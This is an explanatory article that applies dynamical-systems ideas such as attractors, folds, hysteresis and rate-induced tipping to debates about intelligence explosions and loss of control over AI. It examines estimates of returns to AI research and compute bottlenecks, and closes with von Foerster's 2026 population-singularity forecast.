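# Whether AI capability growth or loss of control follows attractor or tipping-point dynamics

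## What are attractors and tipping points?

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to some rule, such as a climate, a fishery, a neuron or an economy. An attractor is a state the system returns to after small disturbances. A tipping point is a condition at which a small further change moves the system to a different state. Mathematicians developed the theory, and ecologists and climate scientists made it widely known. People who debate artificial intelligence have since borrowed the terms, mostly to describe the worry that growth in AI capabilities will at some point become self-reinforcing and much faster, and the worry that people will lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems (loss of control).

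People on every side of the argument use this language. In September 2026 TIME published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), a report about alarm among researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The same month Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, wrote that the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though newer systems are probably getting close. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, supports a much more optimistic forecast about superintelligent AI with the claim that "Cooperation is a convergent attractor in complex adaptive systems".

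The terms "attractor" and "tipping point" don't specify which quantity is changing, which outside condition matters, or where the system started, and whether a claim that uses them is true depends on these details.

### The terms, on one equation

One equation is enough to show nearly all of them:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3$$

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The state variable, x, is the quantity whose change the model describes, and the control parameter, a, is an outside condition whose changes affect x. In a climate model, x might be the average temperature and a the strength of the sunlight. The middle term on the right is a feedback that pushes x further from zero in whichever direction it has already moved. The last term pushes x back toward zero. It has a negligible effect when x is small but outweighs the other terms when x is large.

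When a = 0, the right side is zero at x = −1, 0 and +1, so x can rest at any of the three, but only −1 and +1 are stable. A small push from −1 to −0.9 makes the right side −0.17, which brings x back down, and a push from −1 to −1.1 makes it +0.23, which brings x back up. But a push from 0 to 0.1 makes the right side positive, so x keeps rising until it reaches +1. The stable states −1 and +1 are attractors. Every negative starting point leads to −1 and every positive one to +1, and these two sets of starting points are the attractors' basins of attraction. The unstable state at 0 is the boundary between them.

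An attractor need not be a single point. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) also lists closed loops, in which a system settles into a steady oscillation, and chaotic sets. It describes the coexistence of several attractors under identical conditions as the rule in complex systems such as the brain or the climate. If a state is an attractor, nearby starting points lead to it, but its basin may be small, and the system may be in a different one. So even if cooperation is an attractor, a forecast of benevolent AI also needs an argument that AI development starts in cooperation's basin.

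The word "attractor" has testable uses in AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examines whether long conversations between language models end up in stable sets of behaviours regardless of the topic. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes an informal version of this experiment, in which two copies of the same model talk for 30 turns. Different models drifted to different subjects; GPT-5.2, for example, drifted to engineering projects. In both cases the state is a pattern of conversation, so anyone can test for an attractor by varying the starting point and seeing where the conversation goes.

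If a rises slowly while x rests in the lower state, that state and the unstable boundary move toward each other. At a = 0.3, the lower state has moved from −1 to about −0.79, and the boundary from 0 to about −0.34. They meet at x ≈ −0.58 when a ≈ 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)), and beyond that value of a neither exists. This is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, which Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, describe as the collision and annihilation of an attractor and a repeller. Once the lower state disappears, x climbs under its own feedback to the only remaining stable state, at about 1.15.

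This counts as tipping because a small change in a causes a disproportionately large change in x. Raising a from 0 to 0.38 shifts x by less than 0.4, but raising it from 0.38 to 0.39 eventually shifts x by about 1.8.

Suppose someone tries to undo this by turning a back down to 0.38. x barely changes, because the upper state still exists there and x is already in it. The upper state lasts until a falls below about −0.385, where it meets the unstable boundary at x ≈ 0.58 and vanishes, and x then drops to about −1.15. This gap between the outward and return thresholds is called hysteresis. Inside the gap, x depends on its history as well as on a.

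Hysteresis makes a change hard to undo, but not necessarily permanent. In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a system can't leave once it has entered, such as the extinction of a species. The upper state here is not absorbing, since the system leaves it if *a* falls low enough. It becomes permanent in practice if nobody can push *a* that low, which depends on who controls *a* and how far they can lower it, and can't be determined from the shape of the curve. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk define tipping as sudden, drastic and "often irreversible" change, which allows for some tipping to be reversible.

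### Three ways to tip

A system can also leave a basin without a fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes of tipping. A parameter can cross a bifurcation, a value at which the system's set of stable states changes qualitatively; a fold is the simplest case. Noise can push the state over the basin's boundary. Or a parameter can change too fast for the state to follow.

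The cubic example above tips by the bifurcation route. If the parameter passes the fold and stays past it, the system tips however slowly the parameter moved. But *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system can overshoot a critical level and still recover if the overshoot is short compared with the system's own timescale. Suppose x rests at −1 and a jumps from 0 to 0.395, about 0.01 past the fold. It then takes x a little over twenty time units to move through the region where the lower state used to be. If a returns to 0 before x passes 0, x goes back to −1. The point of no return therefore comes after a passes the fold, when x crosses the boundary that will exist once a is back at its original value.

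Noise can cause tipping without any change in a. Ritchie and colleagues compare the system to a ball in a well next to a hilltop, where the well is the stable state and the hilltop is the basin boundary. A hard enough kick, or an unlucky run of small ones, takes the ball over. In the cubic system, the kick has to move x by 1 at a = 0 but only by 0.45 at a = 0.3. The height of the hill above the well falls more steeply, from 0.25 to about 0.025. For weak noise, the average wait before an escape grows exponentially with that height, so a change in a parameter can make a practically impossible escape routine even if the parameter never reaches its fold. The timing remains random, which limits what any early-warning signal could detect.

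Some descriptions of AI risk have this shape. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) characterises gradual loss of control as an accumulation of lesser disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In the terms used here, drift in a shrinks the basin and a shock does the rest. But the translation only goes through if there is a boundary to be pushed over. A society in which each disruption does a proportionate amount of damage could go through exactly the same series of disruptions, and end up badly off, without tipping at any stage. (The phrase "critical state" often appears in the same discussions. It usually refers to self-organised criticality, a separate theory about slowly driven systems that settle by themselves where disturbances of every size occur.)

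The cubic equation cannot show the route through speed. As long as a stays under 0.385, the right side is negative at x = −0.58, so x can't climb past that point no matter how abruptly a moves. Ashwin and colleagues use a different equation, which in slightly altered letters is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x + s)^2 - m, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = v$$

with m a positive constant and s a parameter that rises at the steady rate v. Hold s still at any value you like. There is a stable state at x = −s − √m and an unstable boundary at x = −s + √m, and the distance between them is 2√m whatever s is. There is no fold anywhere along s, and no value of s is dangerous in itself.

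Let s rise, though, and the stable state and its boundary both slide downwards at speed v, with x chasing them. To see whether x keeps up, measure its position relative to the moving pair by writing y = x + s. Since s adds v to the speed, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - (m - v)$$

When v is below m, y has a stable resting point at −√(m − v) and a boundary at +√(m − v), so x follows its moving resting point at a fixed distance. As v approaches m, the resting point and boundary of y move together. When v exceeds m, the right side is positive everywhere, so y increases without limit from any starting point. For example, if m = 1 and the system starts from rest, x trails its moving resting point by 0.5 indefinitely at v = 0.75. At v = 1.01, x changes slowly for about thirty time units and then grows rapidly without limit.

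The critical rate also depends on the starting position, and is lower for a system that begins partway towards the boundary. With m = 1, starting y at 0.5 lowers the critical rate from 1 to 0.75.

Two states meet and vanish at v = m, as in a fold, but Ashwin and colleagues explain that only the ability to track the stable state disappears. The stable state itself still exists for every value of s. Wieczorek, who co-wrote that paper, states the practical consequence in *Rate‑Induced Tipping Points* (2013), which says that some systems have no critical levels but do have critical rates.

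Ashwin and colleagues show that all three routes can occur in the same system, using a simple model of the Earth's average temperature. In the model, ice reflects sunlight, so cooling produces ice, which causes more cooling. Reducing incoming sunlight by 0.04% of its present value each year eventually takes the model across a fold. Random forcing alone can push it over the boundary into an ice-covered state. The rate of change can also matter when the reflectivity settings shift smoothly from one fixed level to another. With the same start and end levels, the temperature recovers if the rate constant is 0.18 per year but not if it is 0.19.

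Ritchie and colleagues think the speed of change deserves more attention, because climate, infrastructure and economies now face outside conditions that change quickly and keep them far from equilibrium. They add that in some systems, reversing a dangerous trend too fast can itself cause tipping.

One of the most common arguments about AI is that its capabilities would grow faster than society's capacity to steer and adapt, which Chan and colleagues list as the first risk of an intelligence explosion. This might be an example of the speed route, but a lag alone is little evidence of that, because in the equation a system below its critical rate also lags permanently while still tracking. To establish the speed route, someone would have to show that institutions stop following altogether above some pace, and that the same total change would have been manageable if spread over a longer time.

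### What people mistake for tipping

Exponential growth is the most frequent case. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes one industry leader as saying "We are in the Singularity" and notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". These claims are very different. If dx/dt = kx, then x multiplies by the same factor in every interval of the same length, so no moment on the curve is special. A finite-time singularity, where the solution reaches infinity at a definite date, requires faster than exponential growth. When an exponential passes "human level" or any other line, the line's position reflects the choice of whoever drew it.

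Crossing the threshold may still have enormous consequences. A river can rise smoothly until it tops a levee and the levee fails. The sudden change is in the levee, which is a second system with its own state variable, so an argument for tipping has to be about the levee. A smooth capability trend could likewise push some institution past a fold, but showing that the trend is exponential is not evidence for or against the institution tipping.

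A steep S-curve can be mistaken for a tipping point in two cases. The first is growth over time that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, as in dx/dt = kx(1 − x), where x rises from near 0 to 1. The steepest point, at x = 1/2, can look dramatic on a chart, but it lies inside a single basin of attraction, where every positive starting value leads to x = 1. The second is a steep response to a changing condition. In dx/dt = tanh(10a) − x, raising a from −0.1 to 0.1 moves the resting value of x from −0.76 to 0.76, which would look like a jump in coarse measurements. Lowering a again moves the resting value back along the same path, because each value of a has only one stable state.

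*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues against the intelligence explosion partly on the ground that "No phase transition, no inflection point" has appeared, and shows model error falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025. An inflection point on an S-curve is where growth stops speeding up, so its absence is an odd reason to doubt runaway growth. A more serious problem is that the cubic system would also produce a smooth record right up to its fold. The smooth trend is decent evidence that no break had happened by 2025, but weak evidence about untried conditions, such as AI systems doing most of the research.

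Self-sustaining acceleration is growth whose rate keeps rising because AI speeds up AI research, even if outside inputs don't grow. Chan and colleagues analyse it using r, the returns to research effort, which compares the returns to research labour with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Once AI research is fully automated, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a constant rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. The threshold at r = 1 separates qualitatively different behaviour, so a mathematician could reasonably call it a bifurcation.

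However, it lacks the other features of the cubic example. It has no second stable state, and nothing jumps as r passes 1, since progress at r = 1.01 accelerates only slightly. It also has no hysteresis in r. As Chan and colleagues say, the acceleration lasts only as long as the condition holds, so if r falls back to 0.99, progress starts to slow again, though the capabilities already gained remain. An intelligence explosion of this kind could be fast enough to overwhelm everyone and still have almost none of the structure that "tipping point" implies. Conversely, an institution could tip into dependence on AI while AI capabilities were hardly growing.

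The last of these confusions, and probably the most consequential, is about irreversibility. The online essay *Is This the Singularity?* asks "So are we reaching that point of no return?" and then discusses AI writing its own code and possibly improving itself without supervision. Self-improvement is a form of growth, which people may or may not be able to reverse. Ritchie and colleagues reserve "point of no return" for cases in which reversing the outside condition no longer prevents tipping.

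A loss can be permanent without any feedback behind it. Suppose an irreversible event has a constant 1% chance of happening each year. After 69 years, the probability that it has happened reaches one half. The state after the event is absorbing, but the system reaches it without crossing a threshold or accelerating. A lasting loss can also arrive gradually. In explicit contrast to scenarios of abrupt takeover, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes incremental improvements in AI undermining human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human labour and thinking in each. Whether feedback drives that process and whether people could reverse it are separate questions.

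Each of these claims calls for its own kind of evidence, and for most of them a single dramatic event is not enough.

| Claim | What someone would have to observe | What is too little |
|---|---|---|
| A state is an attractor | Varied starting points end there, and the system returns after a small push | The system is there now |
| Tipping at a fold | A small, slow change in a condition causes a large shift, and undoing it takes moving the condition well past where the shift occurred | One abrupt change |
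| Tipping by noise | Two regimes persist under the same conditions; small shocks die out and larger ones switch the regime | A big shock with a big effect |
| Tipping by speed | The same total change in conditions tips the system when fast and not when slow | A growing or lasting lag |
| Exponential growth | A constant growth rate | A milestone passed |
| Steep S-curve | Growth levels off, or the response retraces its path when the condition reverses | A steep stretch on a chart |
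| Self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs such as staff and chips hold steady | Faster progress alongside faster spending |
| Absorbing state | No change in conditions within anyone's reach brings the old state back | Nobody has reversed it so far |

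## When does AI research that feeds on itself keep speeding up?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Much of the later writing on runaway AI progress starts from this argument.

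Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop in which machines design better machines, but it doesn't follow that the loop produces an explosion. That depends on how each improvement compares with the one before. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first.

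In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good and say the explosion could fail to happen if good ideas get harder to find or the loop runs into a bottleneck. They also note that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement. For example, better computer chips power better chip-design tools. But Chan and colleagues point out that the hardware industry has needed far more researchers over time just to sustain its rate of progress.

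### The feedback equation

To compare the strength of the loop with the rising difficulty of research, Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists use for innovation in general. In slightly altered letters, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-B}E^{L}$$

Here A is software quality, meaning roughly how much useful AI a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and E is effective research labour, human and artificial together. L stands for the returns to research labour, and B for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Both are easiest to read off the growth rate of A, which comes from dividing by A:

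$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-B}E^{L}$$

Doubling the research workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power L. If L is below 1, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Doubling software quality divides the growth rate by 2 to the power B. If B = 1, a workforce of constant size improves software half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is twice as good. If all the researchers are human, keeping up the pace requires hiring more of them.

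Full automation changes this because the workforce then grows with the software. If AI systems do all the research, and the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA for some constant k. Chan and colleagues get the same relation when the gains go into training more capable systems instead of running more copies, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable. Substituting kA for E gives

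$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+L-B}, \qquad c = k^{L}$$

and the growth rate becomes cA to the power L − B. It rises as A rises if L is greater than B, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if L is smaller. The ratio L/B is r, the returns to research effort, so this is the threshold at r = 1 described earlier.

For example, let L = 0.7 and B = 1. Each doubling of software quality doubles the AI workforce, but the extra difficulty outweighs the extra labour, so the growth rate drops by 19% and the next doubling takes 23% longer. Software keeps improving without any upper limit, but ever more slowly. If instead L = 1 and B = 0.7, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before.

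Values of r can be compared between papers only if the papers define r the same way. If one paper uses r for the ratio L/B and another uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + L − B, the threshold is 1 in both, but other values differ. When L = 0.5 and B = 0.25, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.25. The definition is worth checking in Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a theoretical paper that also covers the time between rounds of research.

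### When the threshold moves

The equation treats L and B as constants, which is a strong assumption because research could get much harder as a field exhausts its current methods. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) lets the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of research vary with capability. The paper's central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is above 1 if a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and below 1 if the effect dies away.

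Burtsev measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale. The feedback gain is the proportional rise in research productivity for each unit of x, and the hardening of the research frontier is the proportional fall for each unit of x because the remaining problems are harder. The reproduction number is the gain divided by the hardening. The gain is the potential benefit of better AI to research multiplied by what Burtsev calls operational closure, the fraction of that benefit that reaches a successor system after testing, integration and training.

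When the coefficients are constant and there is no delay, this is the same ratio as before. Let x be the natural logarithm of A. The speed of x is then the growth rate of A, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,e^{Lx}e^{-Bx}$$

The gain is L, the hardening is B, and the reproduction number is r = L/B. A delay between an improvement and its use in research doesn't move the threshold, but it slows whatever happens above it. A bigger research budget doesn't move the threshold either, because in Burtsev's basic model it multiplies the speed of x by the same factor at every level of capability and leaves L and B unchanged. So AI can progress quickly below the threshold and slowly above it.

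Suppose the gain is constant at 3, all of it reaches the successor systems, and the hardening is 2/(1 − x), which grows without limit as x approaches 1, the most that the current style of research can deliver. The reproduction number is then 3(1 − x)/2. It starts at 1.5 when x = 0, falls to 1 at x = 1/3, and is 0.75 at x = 1/2. With no delay, the speed of progress is proportional to (1 − x)²e³ˣ, which rises until x = 1/3 and then declines. The acceleration ends by itself, when progress is only 21% faster than at the start.

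Burtsev's own simulation with a gain of 3 is less favourable at first, because he lets only half of the gain reach successor systems at x = 0. The reproduction number therefore starts at 0.75, exceeds 1 between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, and peaks at 1.06. He also ran the model with other gains and recorded when each run reached x = 0.5 and x = 0.8, which he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Both thresholds are arbitrary, and he set the time scale so that the run without feedback reaches the lower one after 24 years, in line with expert surveys.

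| Potential gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, the system never comes near the threshold, but feedback still brings the upper mark forward by about 22 years. With a gain of 3, the system briefly crosses the threshold, and the mark comes forward by 71 years. Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of trajectory, not to make forecasts, and says that no direct empirical estimates exist for the gain, how fast the closure rises or how sharply research gets harder.

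Whether the acceleration ends itself also depends on what Burtsev assumes about the frontier. If difficulty goes to infinity at a finite x and the gain doesn't, the reproduction number must fall below 1 before x reaches that point. With constant hardening, it never would. Burtsev adds that a new architecture or scientific insight could move the limit outward, which would raise the reproduction number at once and could start another episode. With a gain of 15, the acceleration passes both marks before it ends. So a finite frontier is a good reason not to extrapolate an acceleration forever, but it gives little reason to expect a small one.

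### Several laboratories and several loops

The discussion so far has covered a single developer. Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from each other, and finds that they can exceed the threshold together even when none of them exceeds it alone.

Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.5 times as large at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Alone, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.6, so its feedback fades. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.6 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's, or 1.1 in total, which puts the pair above the threshold of 1. In general, the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers is the factor by which improvements multiply per round once their proportions across the laboratories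 have settled, and in this example it is 1.1.

In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that share a lot, none of them above the threshold alone, take 2.8 years to get from the lower mark to the upper one. Three laboratories that share less take 6.1 years, even though they put in 25% more research effort. The parameters are again illustrative, but the result means that a low reproduction number measured inside one company would not rule out acceleration in the industry, and that secrecy between companies could lower the industry's number.

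A more immediate problem is that r describes a world where AI systems do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in a form that also covers partial automation. Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1% (an elasticity above 1) while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

The level of software, A, affects its own rate of improvement, dA/dt, through two paths whose elasticities add. The first is direct. Existing software makes the next advance easier or harder to find, with elasticity 1 − B in the equation above. The second runs through AI capability, because better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. Its elasticity is the product of the elasticities of these two steps, so a low elasticity at either step lowers the whole product. Under full automation the product equals L, and the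 condition becomes 1 − B + L > 1, which is r > 1 again. Before full automation the product is generally smaller, because AI does only part of the research.

The elasticities can also fall as AI improves, which produces what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. One reason is that AI may be good at improving only part of the training process. If training a model requires two processes that each cost 50 units, making one of them ten times cheaper reduces the total cost from 100 to 55, but making it a hundred times cheaper only reduces the total to 50.5. Another reason is that there may be little room left to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. The acceleration could also be limited to abilities that help with AI research and do little for the wider economy, if progress elsewhere depends on data that is hard to collect.

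Other loops speed up progress. Better AI can earn money that pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines economic loops like this one with technological loops between research sectors. It uses the same matrix calculation as for the laboratories, with stocks such as software and chips in their place. Each entry is the percentage by which additions to one stock increase when another stock rises by 1%. If the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1, the combined loops overcome diminishing returns, even if each would be too weak by itself.

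In a simple simulation calibrated to AI trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They add that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic feedback loops out of their main calibration, partly because those loops are slower.

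Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a different part of the basic equation, the assumption that E = kA. This implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can match a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore splits progress into efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of computation on the tasks it can do, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

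Acceleration then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, so the smaller of the two returns to research determines whether progress accelerates. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need humans hold up everything else. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

### How good are the estimates?

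The best-known estimates of r come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used historical data on three subfields of AI research, including language models and computer vision. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. An earlier estimate for computer chess, which Tadepalli includes in a comparison, is 0.83.

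Chan and colleagues list several reasons why these values could be wrong:

- They measure efficiency in training AI systems, whereas the number of AI researchers that fit on a stock of chips depends on efficiency in running them.
- They come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some improvements, such as the transformer architecture, give large gains only at large scale, so part of what looks like software progress may depend on more chips. This would make r lower when the stock of chips is fixed.
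- Most of them leave out improvements made after the initial training, which would make r higher.
- Ho and Whitfill count research labour by the number of people publishing in a field, which could bias r in either direction.

More generally, economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, so applying them to the speeds of an intelligence explosion means extrapolating far beyond that range.

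Even a correct r wouldn't determine how fast progress accelerates, because r is a ratio and the acceleration depends on the difference L − B. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives L = 1.40 and B = 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, with software quality initially doubling every 4.5 months and no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. But an L of 1.40 means doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, which is strange if researchers duplicate each other's work. L also can't exceed 1 in Tadepalli's model. If L and B were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

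Tadepalli's own estimates are less favourable to acceleration than Ho and Whitfill's. He puts the returns for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An efficiency return of 1.07 means each doubling of cumulative research input has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain the pace. He then drew the model's inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments stops the acceleration.

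That possibility may be the most serious objection to all of these estimates. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays fixed, more and more of them will be waiting to run experiments. One way to model this is to let effective research labour rise as A to the power s, with s below 1, instead of in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A to the power sL − B, so research speeds up only if r exceeds 1/s. The averaged estimates above give an r of about 1.39, so acceleration would require s to be above about 0.72.

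Nobody knows the value of s. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the computing needed for the experiments and the largest runs in the same proportion. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and they might get better at it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the main attempt at measurement, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for experimental computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive.

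Some evidence about AI labour counts against acceleration. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They quickly found low-cost improvements, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, and their returns fell much faster than the returns to spending on human labour. The experiment covers one optimisation task and the returns curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about research that opens up new directions.

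Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has not yet crossed the threshold, based on a rough calculation that multiplies three factors. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. The second is the response of capability to efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index, and this would have to be at least 15% for the product to exceed 1.

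The paper estimates how much each point has added to engineers' output by comparing two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and more recently Anthropic's staff estimated that it multiplied their output by four. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, so the true value per point may be lower.

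The 15% requirement is uncertain, though. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but one of the estimates the paper lists is tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% would meet. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. The 9% is an average over a period when the authors believe the value of a point was rising, so the current value could be higher. In a note published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

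Chan and colleagues cite this same calculation when they say that automation has not yet reached the threshold, so their statement isn't a second piece of evidence. The calculation doesn't conflict with estimates of r above 1, because it concerns today's partial automation, while those estimates concern what would happen after full automation. The feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough once AI does the rest of the work.

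### Is this threshold a tipping point?

Crossing r = 1 is not a tipping point in the strict sense, because it lacks the jump, the second stable state and the hysteresis of the cubic example. In the feedback equation with B = 1 and r = 1.01, the growth rate rises by only 0.7% with each doubling of software quality, so progress would need more than 300 doublings to become ten times faster. Burtsev's model also changes smoothly at the threshold, since the rate at which small improvements amplify increases gradually from zero as the reproduction number rises above 1. A large acceleration requires r to be well above 1, and it builds gradually if r rises gradually.

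Whether r is above or below 1, software quality rises from every positive starting value, so there is no boundary between basins. Burtsev's run with a gain of 3 has no such boundary either, even though its reproduction number passes 1 at a particular level of capability, around x = 0.11. Ordinary research raises x past that level anyway, and x would climb back if a setback pushed it below.

A real tipping point would require some force that pulls capability down when there is too little of it. Suppose AI capability decays at a constant rate d unless someone maintains it, so that

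$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+L-B} - dA$$

If L is greater than B, there is now an unstable level of A at which progress and decay balance. Below it A shrinks towards zero, and above it A grows faster and faster. Software doesn't decay like this, but the effort behind it might. A company whose AI earns too little to pay for its staff and chips has to cut back, which makes its next system less competitive, while a company just above that level can afford a better system each time. To show that AI research has this kind of tipping point, someone would have to show that the industry's funding works this way and that r exceeds 1.

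## Does self-accelerating growth run away or level off?

When r is above 1, the feedback equation in the previous section makes software quality infinite on a definite date. In the worked case where full automation makes progress ten times faster within about 17 months, that date is at about month 19. Nobody expects that to happen, so what would growth do instead?

The simplest equation with this behaviour is

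$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2$$

Doubling y quadruples its rate of increase, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If y starts at y₀, the solution is

$$y(t) = \frac{y_0}{1 - y_0 t}$$

With y₀ = 1, y reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1, where the denominator becomes zero and y has a finite-time singularity. The singularity's timing depends on the starting value, so lowering y₀ to 0.9 delays it to about t = 1.11.

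Modellers take the date to mean that the equation must stop describing the world by then. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, derived such a date for AI and added that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. Toby Ord takes the same view in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but points out that an equation can be very useful before it fails. For example, y grows from 10 to 1,000 between t = 0.9 and t = 0.999, so a model that broke down at t = 0.999 would still have correctly predicted a hundredfold rise in about a tenth of a time unit.

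### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known test of such an equation is about human population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) summarises their reasoning: people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster instead of slower. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the model as

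$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{1+k}$$

with a best-fit k of about 1, which makes it almost exactly the y² equation. The fitted curve is roughly 180 billion people divided by the number of years left until its singularity, which von Foerster and his students placed on 13 November 2026, give or take about five years.

That day has passed. The curve gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the United Nations forecasts the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

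The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, almost as soon as the paper came out, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whose comments appear in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*. (UA.News calls the model exponential, but an exponential curve does not reach infinity at any date.) Total population took another three decades to fall behind the model's curve, which IBTimes UK says happened in about 1993. In 1987 Umpleby could still publish a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

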